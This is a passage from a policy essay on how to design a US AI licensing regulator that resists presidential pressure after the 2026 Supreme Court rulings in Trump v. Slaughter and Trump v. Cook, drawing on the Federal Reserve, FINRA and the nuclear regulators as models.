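The licence statute needs a regulator to grant licences, judge safety evidence and act against developers who train without permission. Until June 2026, a drafter who wanted that regulator to withstand a hostile president would have modelled it on an independent commission such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The commissions' main defence was for-cause removal protection, which let the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has now struck down that protection for the FTC, and probably for most other commissions.

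### What made a commission independent

Congress usually gave a commission several protections, each with its own weakness.

| Feature | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | A new president inherits members whom earlier presidents chose | The president usually picks the chair, who controls the staff and the agenda |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Seats fall vacant one at a time, and a term can outlast the president who filled the seat | Many members leave early |
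| Party balance | No party may hold more than a bare majority of seats | Seats reserved for the other party stay vacant longer |
| Removal only for cause | A member can defy the president and keep the job | The Supreme Court never settled what counts as cause |
| Its own lawyers | The commission can go to court when the Justice Department would refuse | Most agencies have to rely on the Justice Department |
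| Its own budget requests | The commission can ask Congress for money without White House approval | Congress may still refuse |
| Freedom from White House review | The commission can issue a rule that the president's staff dislike | The exemption came from presidential orders, so a president could end it |

No single feature defined an independent agency. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) compared the statutes of 81 federal agencies and found for-cause protection in only 23, four of which had a single head instead of a commission. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute contained no such protection, but judges and presidents had long acted as if it did.

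### Whether insulation worked

Elections still changed policy at independent agencies, as the net neutrality reversals show, but independence put opponents of the president inside the agency. Datla and Revesz cite Daniel Ho, who studied nine commissions and found that members' party strongly predicted their votes, even after he controlled for the appointing president's party. Other research they cite found that members of the chair's party tend to vote with the chair. A study of the Federal Communications Commission found more dissent and fewer regulations when different parties controlled the White House and Congress. An AI board of this kind would probably have been slow both to weaken a limit and to update it.

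In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), the political scientist David Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that Congress insulated agencies more often under divided government, and that insulated agencies tended to last longer than others. But Congress may have insulated the agencies that had the strongest support, which would have helped them survive anyway, and an agency can survive after its original policy has been abandoned.

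Lewis later became more doubtful about the design. Devins and Lewis (2023) argued in *The Independent Agency Myth* that Republicans and Democrats were arguing about the wrong issue in their fight over independent agencies. They thought that party polarisation had weakened the large commissions, and that presidents and senators neglected the small ones and left seats unfilled. But they did not want Congress to abandon the model.

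Losing an official can hurt a president politically even if the official has no legal protection. In 1975 President Ford vetoed a bill on picketing at building sites after promising his labour secretary, John Dunlop, that he would support it. Dunlop resigned, and every union representative on the president's labour advisory board quit. A respected AI regulator with supporters in Congress might have some protection of this kind, though only against a president who minded the criticism.

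### The 1935 precedent and the 2025 dismissals

For-cause protection rested largely on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, two years into a seven-year term, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, holding that Congress could protect commissioners from dismissal without cause because the commission's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

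When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, and in March Trump dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* had settled whether a president could remove FTC commissioners without cause.

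On 29 June 2026 she lost, six votes to three, in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned for the majority as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. In most states at the time, a governor needed the consent of a council, and the framers deliberately rejected that model.
2. A president cannot do the work alone, so other officials use presidential power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, they can use it against the president's wishes, and voters will not know whom to blame.
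3. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it created the first departments. The Supreme Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster.
4. The justices made an exception in 1935 only because they thought the FTC exercised no executive power. In later cases, the Court treated both writing binding rules and suing companies as executive work.
5. The FTC now does both, and also judges cases itself, under about 80 statutes. The president may therefore dismiss its members at will.

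An AI licensing board would fail the same test. It would write safety rules, decide applications and seek penalties from private companies.

### Why the majority rejected reliance

Courts usually hesitate to overrule a precedent when people have organised their affairs around it. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) to create agencies that presidents could not control. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem". In his view, a commission that does not answer to the president tends to answer to Congress instead, and long use does not entitle Congress to the president's power. He added that the opinion was badly reasoned and conflicted with later rulings, and that lower courts could not agree on which agencies it covered.

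Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal. She thought the majority had valued accountability to the president above stability and impartiality, which the framers also wanted. More than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions, and Congress had given the commissions broad powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them.

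Her most useful point for a drafter is that the other protections depend on the rule against dismissal. Without that rule, a president can get around a party-balance requirement by dismissing every member from the other party, cut short a seven-year term, or even reduce a commission to its chair. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members left.

### What the ruling left open

The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may still create independent bodies that exercise no executive power, such as ones that assist Congress. It left undecided whether Congress can give for-cause protection to the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. Justice Thomas did not join the passage that reserves these questions, so it had five votes. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the justices upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

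The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the ruling formally covers only the FTC, but that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are precarious. The dissenters named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Sotomayor asked why monetary policy should be the exception, and how closely an agency must resemble the early national banks to qualify. The majority did not answer, so a drafter should not count on a court extending the Federal Reserve's exception to an AI regulator.

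### White House review

The president had already tightened control over the commissions before he dismissed Slaughter. Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) requires independent agencies to submit significant rules to a White House office for review before publishing them. The president's budget director may set performance standards for agency heads and, where the law allows, stop agencies from spending on particular activities. Each agency must also have a White House liaison. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

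The order also makes the president's and attorney general's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees. A president could therefore announce that separate stages of training do not count together towards the licence threshold, and the regulator's staff would have to follow that reading. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to accept it, but they could rule on it only if someone with a right to sue brought a case.

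Congress could try to exempt the AI regulator from White House review. Datla and Revesz argued in 2013 that a president may impose such review on any agency unless a statute forbids it, which implies that Congress can forbid it. After *Slaughter*, a president could argue that the exemption interferes with presidential control over subordinates. The exemption would also achieve little if the president could threaten to fire the agency's chair.

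### Why delegated power is hard to take back

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but worried about the result. Congress had given the commissions power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and presidents now control both powers. Congress delegated these powers by simple majority, but it may need two-thirds of both chambers to take them back, because a president would probably veto any bill that did so.

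Likewise, if the licence statute let the regulator redefine a training run or waive the safety conditions, a hostile president would inherit that power and could veto a bill to withdraw it. Gorsuch also urged his colleagues to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. Both points count against a general standard such as "unreasonable risk".

### The tools that remain

A quorum rule prevents a board from acting when too few members are in office. Senators can stop the board by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, and a president who dismisses most of the members can no longer use the board's powers. The legal risk is low, because many agencies already have quorum rules and the Constitution requires Senate consent for senior appointments. But a board without a quorum cannot enforce the law or update it. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board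 in January 2025, the board fell to two members, one short of its quorum, and could not decide cases for most of the year. Senate confirmation is also a weak check on a president whose party controls the Senate.

Supermajority voting works best with party balance. The president's party normally holds a bare majority of seats, so requiring one more vote than a majority gives the other party a veto. The Congressional Research Service warns that this may leave an agency slow to act or unable to act. The voting rule carries moderate legal risk. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but it has not ruled on a voting rule meant to frustrate the president's appointees. Party balance may be more vulnerable because it restricts whom the president can choose, and the majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot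 work".

Congress can also require public notice, independent tests of the evidence, written reasons and a waiting period before any change to the limit takes effect. Developers and opponents of a change could then challenge a careless decision in court. These procedures carry the least legal risk, because agencies already work under similar ones. They would give China some warning that the limit was about to weaken, but they would also delay a necessary tightening. They also cannot stop a patient administration that follows every step from weakening the limit.

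A statute could leave licensing to a technical director whom the board appoints and can dismiss only for cause. The president could then remove the director only by replacing or pressuring the board's members. The Supreme Court has upheld protection for some lower officials since 1886, but *Slaughter* casts doubt on those rulings. Even a protected director could not have the final word, because under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) a senior official must be able to review licensing decisions. Ordinary civil servants are also losing protection under a 2026 rule, cited by Gorsuch, that makes dismissal easier in tens of thousands more posts.

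Federal judges are harder to influence because they have life tenure. Congress could provide that no licence takes effect until a court has found that the developer met the safety conditions. But the Constitution limits federal judges to deciding legal cases, so they could not set the threshold or write safety rules. A specialised tribunal like the Tax Court could do more technical work, but its judges' protection from removal would be less certain, since the *Slaughter* majority left that question open. Either kind of court would be slow and would need outside experts to explain the evidence.

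The president cannot fire the leaders of a private standards body. Congress has used this model for the electricity grid, where a private organisation drafts reliability standards and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. An AI standards body could attract better engineers than a government office, but they might come from the companies that the standards restrict. The more independent such a body is, the more vulnerable it is to legal challenge. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law on horse racing because the FTC could not change the rules that a private authority wrote. Congress fixed the law by giving that power to the FTC, which the president now controls.

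Finally, Congress could create an advisory body that tests models and publishes warnings but cannot grant or refuse a licence. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* proposes similar advisory agencies that would draft legislation for Congress. The president could not dismiss their members, because they would exercise no executive power, but for the same reason they could not stop a training run. Giving their findings automatic legal force would also be risky. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which an official removable only by Congress decided on spending cuts that the president had to carry out.

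### A five-member licensing board

Suppose the licence statute sets a maximum threshold of 10^26 operations and lets a five-member board choose a lower one. The president appoints the members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board has lowered the threshold to 10^25. A new president has three allies on the board who want to raise it, and the other two object.

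| Voting rule | Can the three allies raise the threshold? | Could three members lower it over two objections? | What if the president dismisses the two objectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | Yes | The allies can still raise it |
| Four-fifths of members in office | No | No | The three remaining members can raise it |
| Four votes for any change | No | No | The allies need a fourth vote |
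| Four votes to raise, three to lower | No | Yes | The allies need a fourth vote |

If the number of votes needed depends on how many members are in office, the president can dismiss the members who object to raising the threshold, and the remaining allies can raise it the same day. If the statute instead requires four votes, three allies cannot raise it alone, and the president has to fill at least one empty seat. The president cannot do this under the general law on acting officials, which does not cover members of independent boards. The nominee could not come from the president's party, but could be an independent or a member of the other party who opposed the limit. Confirmation would take 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president.

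The president might not even need the Senate to confirm a replacement. After the president fires one objector, the other may vote with the president's allies to keep their own job, which would make four votes. The Supreme Court gave this as a reason for removal protection in 1935, saying that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person.

At best, the four-vote rule protects the lower threshold only as long as a majority of senators refuse to confirm a fourth ally. Raising the 10^26 maximum written into the statute would normally take 60 senators. Congress should therefore put the most important limits in the statute and leave the board only decisions that need regular updating.

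The same rule can also weaken the restraint even if no one is dismissed, because two members could stop the board from lowering the threshold when better training methods make it out of date. Requiring four votes to raise the threshold but only three to lower it would solve this problem. A sympathetic majority could then keep the limit up to date, and a hostile majority of three could not raise it. Opponents in Congress would object that each reduction is easier to make than to reverse, so this version would be harder to pass.

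Because a voting rule on the threshold does not cover individual licences, the statute should also require a majority vote and written findings on the safety conditions for each licence. It should bar new licences while the board lacks a quorum. A president who emptied the board would then block training runs that developers wanted to start, giving them a reason to press for new members. Some developers might instead train without a licence if they expected nobody to prosecute them.

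The drafter should also plan for losing in court. When the Supreme Court struck down removal protections in earlier cases, it left the agencies' powers in place, as it had in *Chadha*. The licence statute therefore needs another fallback clause providing that, if a court invalidates the four-vote rule, the board can still lower the threshold but can no longer raise it. A president who successfully challenged the rule would then still need a new Act of Congress to relax the limit.

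## The Federal Reserve as a model

When the Supreme Court ended removal protection for the Federal Trade Commission, it made an exception for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which sets short-term interest rates and supervises many banks. Presidents often want lower rates than the Fed does, because cheap credit creates jobs quickly and the inflation comes later. A president tempted to allow a burst of large training runs would similarly be weighing an early gain against later harm, so the Fed is an obvious model for an AI regulator.

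### How the Fed resists pressure

The president appoints the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors, with the Senate's consent, for 14-year terms. One term expires every two years, so a president who filled only seats whose terms had expired would need about seven years to appoint a majority. In practice, many governors leave early.

The governors share control of interest rates with the heads of the regional Reserve Banks. On the Federal Open Market Committee, the governors hold seven of the 12 votes and regional heads hold the other five. Commercial banks own the regional banks, whose directors choose the heads with the governors' approval. The White House has no direct say in that choice, but the heads need the governors to reappoint them every five years. Four governors loyal to a president, a majority of the seven, could therefore put pressure on the regional heads too.

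The Fed pays its costs mainly from interest on the bonds it owns and gives the surplus to the Treasury. When its costs rose above its income in 2022, it recorded the losses against future profits and kept operating without asking Congress for money.

Congress has also given the Fed goals, including maximum employment and stable prices. Since 2012 the Fed has defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation a year. Other agencies publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, so anyone can see when the Fed misses its goals. But a president can pressure those agencies too. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published a weak jobs report.

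### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence using criteria such as who appointed its leaders and whether it had to lend to the government. Germany and Switzerland had the highest scores and averaged about 3 percent inflation, while Spain and New Zealand had the lowest and averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so the more independent banks seemed to keep inflation low without hurting growth or employment.

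But countries with a strong aversion to inflation may both create independent central banks and keep inflation low for other reasons. Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a strong financial sector, which loses money when inflation erodes the value of loans, explains both. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, studied 62 countries and found that the link between independence and low inflation disappeared once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade and political stability. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that in developing countries the wording of the law predicted little about inflation, and that how often central bank governors were replaced predicted it better.

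Later researchers followed the same countries over time, which removes some of these differences. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries and found that inflation fell as legal independence increased, especially in the more democratic ones. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found the largest effect where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians could ignore the new law if constraints were weak, and there was less to fix if constraints were already strong.

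The most relevant case for a bargain with China may be Britain in May 1997, when a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. The long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks. Investors had more faith in the promise of low inflation once ministers no longer set interest rates, even though Parliament could reverse the change.

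These studies suggest that independence probably helps, but less than the first comparison implied, and mainly where politicians respect the law. They also concern low inflation, a goal that almost everyone shares, whereas a future president might campaign against any limit on AI.

### Presidents who pressed the Fed anyway

In 1970 President Nixon made his former adviser Arthur Burns chair of the Fed. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams 2006) uses White House tapes to show Nixon urging Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election. The Fed did so, and by late 1974 inflation had passed 12 percent, although an oil shock and the end of price controls contributed. Burns had the same legal protection from dismissal that governors have now. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2024) estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for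 six months, would permanently raise prices by about 8 percent.

Trump's pressure has been more public. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025) recounts that during 2025 he repeatedly demanded lower rates and threatened to dismiss the chair, Jerome Powell. That September the Senate confirmed his chief economic adviser, Stephen Miran, as a governor, and Miran took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning. Late in 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Powell's testimony about a building renovation. According to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, the department dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not vote to advance Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for the next chair, while the case was open.

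Warsh took office in May. In June the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against the rate cut that Trump wanted (Kuttner 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*). In July Warsh told a House committee that the Fed's independence "came from you" (quoted in Prokerala 2026, *I'd continue to do my job*). But Warsh apparently kept talking to Trump in private, Vogel (2026) wrote in *Wird Kevin Warsh zur "Sockenpuppe" von Donald Trump?* ("Will Kevin Warsh Become Donald Trump's 'Sock Puppet'?"). In September the Fed raised rates.

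### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook's term as a governor runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 another Trump appointee, the housing regulator William Pulte, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she must resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had removed her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. The next day he told reporters that he would soon have a majority on the board.

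Cook sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office during the case. The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices.

The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons for dismissing a governor or, if they could, that any concern about the governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook replied that only failings such as neglect of duty, or ineligibility for the post, could count, which would have ruled out a mortgage she took out before joining the Fed as grounds for dismissal. Roberts rejected all of these positions. He held that courts may review a dismissal and that cause has to meet a "substantial threshold". Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct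 is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the president is really looking for a more agreeable replacement.

But the majority did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct met that threshold. She won because Trump had not followed the necessary procedure. When Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act, courts already understood that a fixed term with removal for cause required notice and a hearing. The president therefore had to explain the evidence, give Cook a way to respond and set a deadline, though an exchange of letters might be enough.

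The majority also upheld removal protection itself, which the government had not challenged. Roberts relied on two earlier banks chartered by Congress, the First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second Bank (1816). Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and presidents could appoint only five of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton had argued for private control because even a suspicion of political interference would damage the First Bank's credit. Roberts reasoned that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, although it is far more powerful than either bank.

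Justice Thomas answered that the early banks had exercised no government power. They did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, and the Fed's designers had modelled it on European central banks. He considered the governors' protection unconstitutional. Justice Barrett thought the majority should not have reached that question and had settled it with a weak analogy. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, would have decided only the two issues the district judge had addressed and ruled for Trump on both.

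Only one of the four dissenters therefore voted against the Fed's independence. Brookings expects the five-justice majority to last but thinks the justices made the exception mainly because they feared what would happen if presidents controlled interest rates.

Trump has since tried again to fire Cook. *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (Tucker and Wiseman, 2026) reported the new attempt in August. In October he formed a panel of administration officials to review the allegations and demanded that Cook attend a White House hearing in November, according to Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026). Her lawyers doubted that the hearing would be legitimate. A president can meet the procedural requirement with his mind already made up, so a governor's protection depends on a judge who will examine the reasons for the firing.

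### A Fed for AI

Some campaigners want to copy this structure. Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026) proposed a federal AI safety commission in April. According to the project's website, Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, the commission's seven members would serve staggered 14-year terms, the president could remove them only for cause, and the commission would fund itself. The plan predates the June rulings, and the removal clause would now be its weakest part.

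To keep that clause, the commission's lawyers would need a historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that, when considering other exceptions, the justices might look for similar independent bodies from the founding era. The nearest early example of federal safety rules for a dangerous machine is probably steamboat boiler inspection, which began in 1838, half a century after the founding. Federal judges appointed the first inspectors, but from 1852 the president appointed the supervising inspectors, who worked under the Treasury. That history supports presidential control more than independence.

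Congress could try to imitate the early banks more closely by chartering a partly private corporation that owned large data centres and rented them out on strict conditions. Like the early banks as Thomas described them, the corporation would use its own property instead of regulating other people's. But it could not stop a developer from training a model in a private data centre. If Congress gave it that power, it would become the kind of regulator that *Slaughter* covers.

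### Giving the job to the Fed itself

Congress could instead make the Fed's governors the licensing authority, since they already have protection from removal. But Roberts wrote in a footnote that the majority upheld the Fed with its existing powers and did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether a training run is safe has almost nothing to do with monetary policy. Brookings points out that Roberts did not define the phrase, and that it might cover even some forms of financial regulation.

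The attempt could also harm the Fed. A president could dismiss a governor over an AI licence and claim that removal protection did not cover that work, when the real aim was to gain a vote for lower interest rates. Brookings raises the same concern about the Fed's financial regulation. Senators who care about stable prices would have good reason to keep AI licensing out of the Fed, whatever they thought of the licence statute.

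### A target, an income and defenders

Congress could still give an ordinary AI board the Fed's other features, but most of them would work less well there.

The Fed's mistakes usually show up in monthly figures, and it can correct many of them. An AI regulator that granted unsafe licences might look successful for years, because the disasters it is supposed to prevent may be rare, sudden and irreversible. A regulator that prevented one would have trouble proving it. The licence statute allows the regulator a narrower target, that nobody does a training run above the threshold without a licence. Inspectors could check this if data centres had to report their computing. But a perfect record would show only that developers had complied, and a president who wanted to raise the threshold could cite that record as proof that the danger had passed.

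An AI board would not have the bond income that funds the Federal Reserve. If it depended on licence fees, it would earn most when it approved many training runs and almost nothing during a pause. An annual charge on large data centres would be better because the amount would not depend on the board's decisions, though a few rich companies would still pay most of it.

Even permanent funding gives an agency limited protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Fed instead of yearly spending laws, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request any money for the next quarter. That July, Republicans in Congress used budget reconciliation to cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

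The Fed differs most from an AI board in who would defend it. If investors think a president is taking over the Fed, they can demand higher interest on long-term government debt the same day, which also makes mortgages more expensive. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* attributes the Fed's autonomy to support from senators, market participants and judges, and the end of the Powell investigation fits that explanation. Investors in AI companies, however, might welcome the dismissal of a strict AI regulator. If Posen was right that central banks owe their independence to a powerful group that wants low inflation, copying the Fed's statute will not protect an AI board without such a group behind it.

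Under a bargain with China, the threat of Chinese retaliation could partly fill the role that bond markets play for the Fed, but it would work more slowly. Bond traders can react to a dismissal within minutes, while Chinese officials might wait months to see what the new board members did.

### The proposals with more support

Most proposals for an AI agency have used models other than the Federal Reserve. The AI Now Institute notes that since 2017 advocates have often called for an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves medicines. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the government's AI safety institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department.

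In 2026 the idea that gained the most support was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. A Lawfare article, whose author had proposed an AI version in April, reports that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. That month, according to Claims Journal (2026), the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, after technology leaders complained about the administration's improvised efforts to slow the release of new models. The accord that companies signed in September did not create such a regulator.

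A private body could update its tests quickly while the government kept the final say. The Cato Institute (2026) doubts that the roles would stay so clearly divided. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges considerable freedom to govern themselves, with the SEC holding powers in reserve, but in 1975 it gave the SEC much more control over their rules.

The SEC's role is the main weakness if the restraint is meant to last. A president who disliked a strict AI standard could leave the private body alone and replace SEC commissioners until the SEC rejected the standard.

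## The nuclear regulators as a precedent

Unlike bank and brokerage regulators, the nuclear regulators had to control a technology that rival states were racing to master. Since 1954 federal law has forbidden anyone to run a commercial reactor without a licence, and no Congress has lifted that ban. The strictness of licensing has changed several times, most recently in 2025 and 2026, when the president pushed the regulator towards faster approvals without changing the underlying law.

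### The state monopoly of 1946

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president could remove only for cause. The AEC owned all the fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. Private researchers could own such a plant only if the AEC judged it too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

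The monopoly restrained companies but not the government, which had more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 1953. A similar AI law would only move the largest training runs from private laboratories to federal ones, so China would have little reason to slow down in return.

Congress also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the AEC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It handled every bill on nuclear matters, saw secret data that other committees could not, and was legally entitled to be kept "fully and currently informed" of the AEC's work. It also came to use legislative vetoes of the kind the Supreme Court later struck down in *Chadha*.

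The joint committee mostly used this power to speed up nuclear development. One observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with almost every advance in civilian nuclear power. In 1956 two of its members, who thought private companies were moving too slowly, proposed that the government build six pilot reactors itself. Congress narrowly rejected the proposal. Congress abolished the committee by ordinary law in 1977, according to the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. A joint committee on AI could make it harder for an administration to hide alarming test results, but legislators who share a programme's secrets may also start to promote it.

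### One agency to promote and police

The full monopoly lasted eight years. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the NRC's own historians, Walker and Wellock (2010), explain that Cold War calculations first led officials to close the field to private companies and then to open it. In 1953 one AEC commissioner warned that the Soviet Union might win a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, and a 1964 law, summarised in notes to the U.S. Code, ended the requirement that the government own their fuel. Congress relaxed these restrictions although the technology had not become any less dangerous. Supporters of the licence statute should expect opponents to cite rivalry with China as a reason to relax limits on AI.

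The 1954 Act gave the AEC three jobs: building weapons, encouraging a nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, privately told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction. They also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no radiation escaped.

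The joint committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, responded by proposing that the expert panel have a basis in statute, that its licensing reports be public, and that every reactor application get a public hearing. The AEC opposed all three reforms, so he attached them to a bill it badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and the bill added $500 million of government cover. General Electric had said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago without such a law. The AEC accepted the reforms, and Congress passed the package in 1957. If AI developers ever need a similar bill from Congress, such as one capping their liability, supporters of a restraint on AI could attach the restraint to that bill.

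By the early 1970s, the AEC had lost the confidence of both utilities, which complained about delays, and critics, who complained about its handling of radiation limits, waste and the emergency cooling of overheated reactors. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC had made a "mockery" of the new law on environmental reviews. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, partly to get reactors approved faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved energy research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, date the start of both agencies to 19 January 1975.

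The Atomic Energy Commission was not cautious, even though its members had for-cause removal protection from the start. They were responsible for the industry's growth as well as its safety, and they could see whether companies were building reactors much sooner than whether the reactors were safe. An AI regulator should therefore have no duty to promote AI. ControlAI's proposal to move the government's AI safety institute out of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, would address the same conflict.

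### The NRC before and after Three Mile Island

The NRC has five members, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president chooses the chair. Congress gave the members the same protection from dismissal that AEC members had. The industry pays most of the agency's budget through fees.

Separating regulation from promotion did not by itself make the NRC strict. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the NRC had put licensing ahead of safety and that some of its offices still had the AEC's promotional outlook.

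The NRC then issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It tightened the training of operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But the NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, so even at its strictest it did not stop companies from opening plants they had already started building.

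New York State succeeded in stopping a nuclear plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant and expected state and local officials to help prepare them. New York refused to help with the plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC licensed Shoreham anyway in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close it in exchange for a financial settlement. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, across its border in New Hampshire, but failed because the NRC changed its rules to accept a plan written by the utility. The licence statute could likewise leave states free to refuse large data centres, which would let governors, whom a president cannot dismiss, block them. However, a developer can move a training run to another state much more easily than a utility can move a power station.

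### Steady standards or excessive caution

Admirers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) credit its independence with keeping safety standards steady. Since Three Mile Island in 1979, no American plant has had as serious an accident. Reactors ran a little over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 percent by the early 2000s, so close supervision did not stop the industry from becoming more productive. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour more nuclear power, think bipartisan support has spared the NRC the policy swings that the Environmental Protection Agency goes through with each change of president.

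Critics think that the same independence let excessive caution take hold, for example in the rule on small doses of radiation. The NRC assumes that any dose may cause some harm, so it has required operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. Scientists petitioned in 2015 to change this assumption. The NRC took until 2021 to refuse, although it conceded that harm from very low doses is generally impossible to detect. In a 1994 survey that utilities commissioned, 41 percent of plant staff said the NRC had retaliated when they did not do as it asked.

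Both accounts exaggerate how well the NRC could resist outside pressure. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its oversight on measured risk and results instead of detailed rules. The NRC was already working on such a system, and it replaced its old one within two years. The new approach was probably better, and both the industry and a former critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised it. But one senator with influence over the budget had hurried a major change through without anyone passing a new law or dismissing a commissioner.

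### Why companies stopped building

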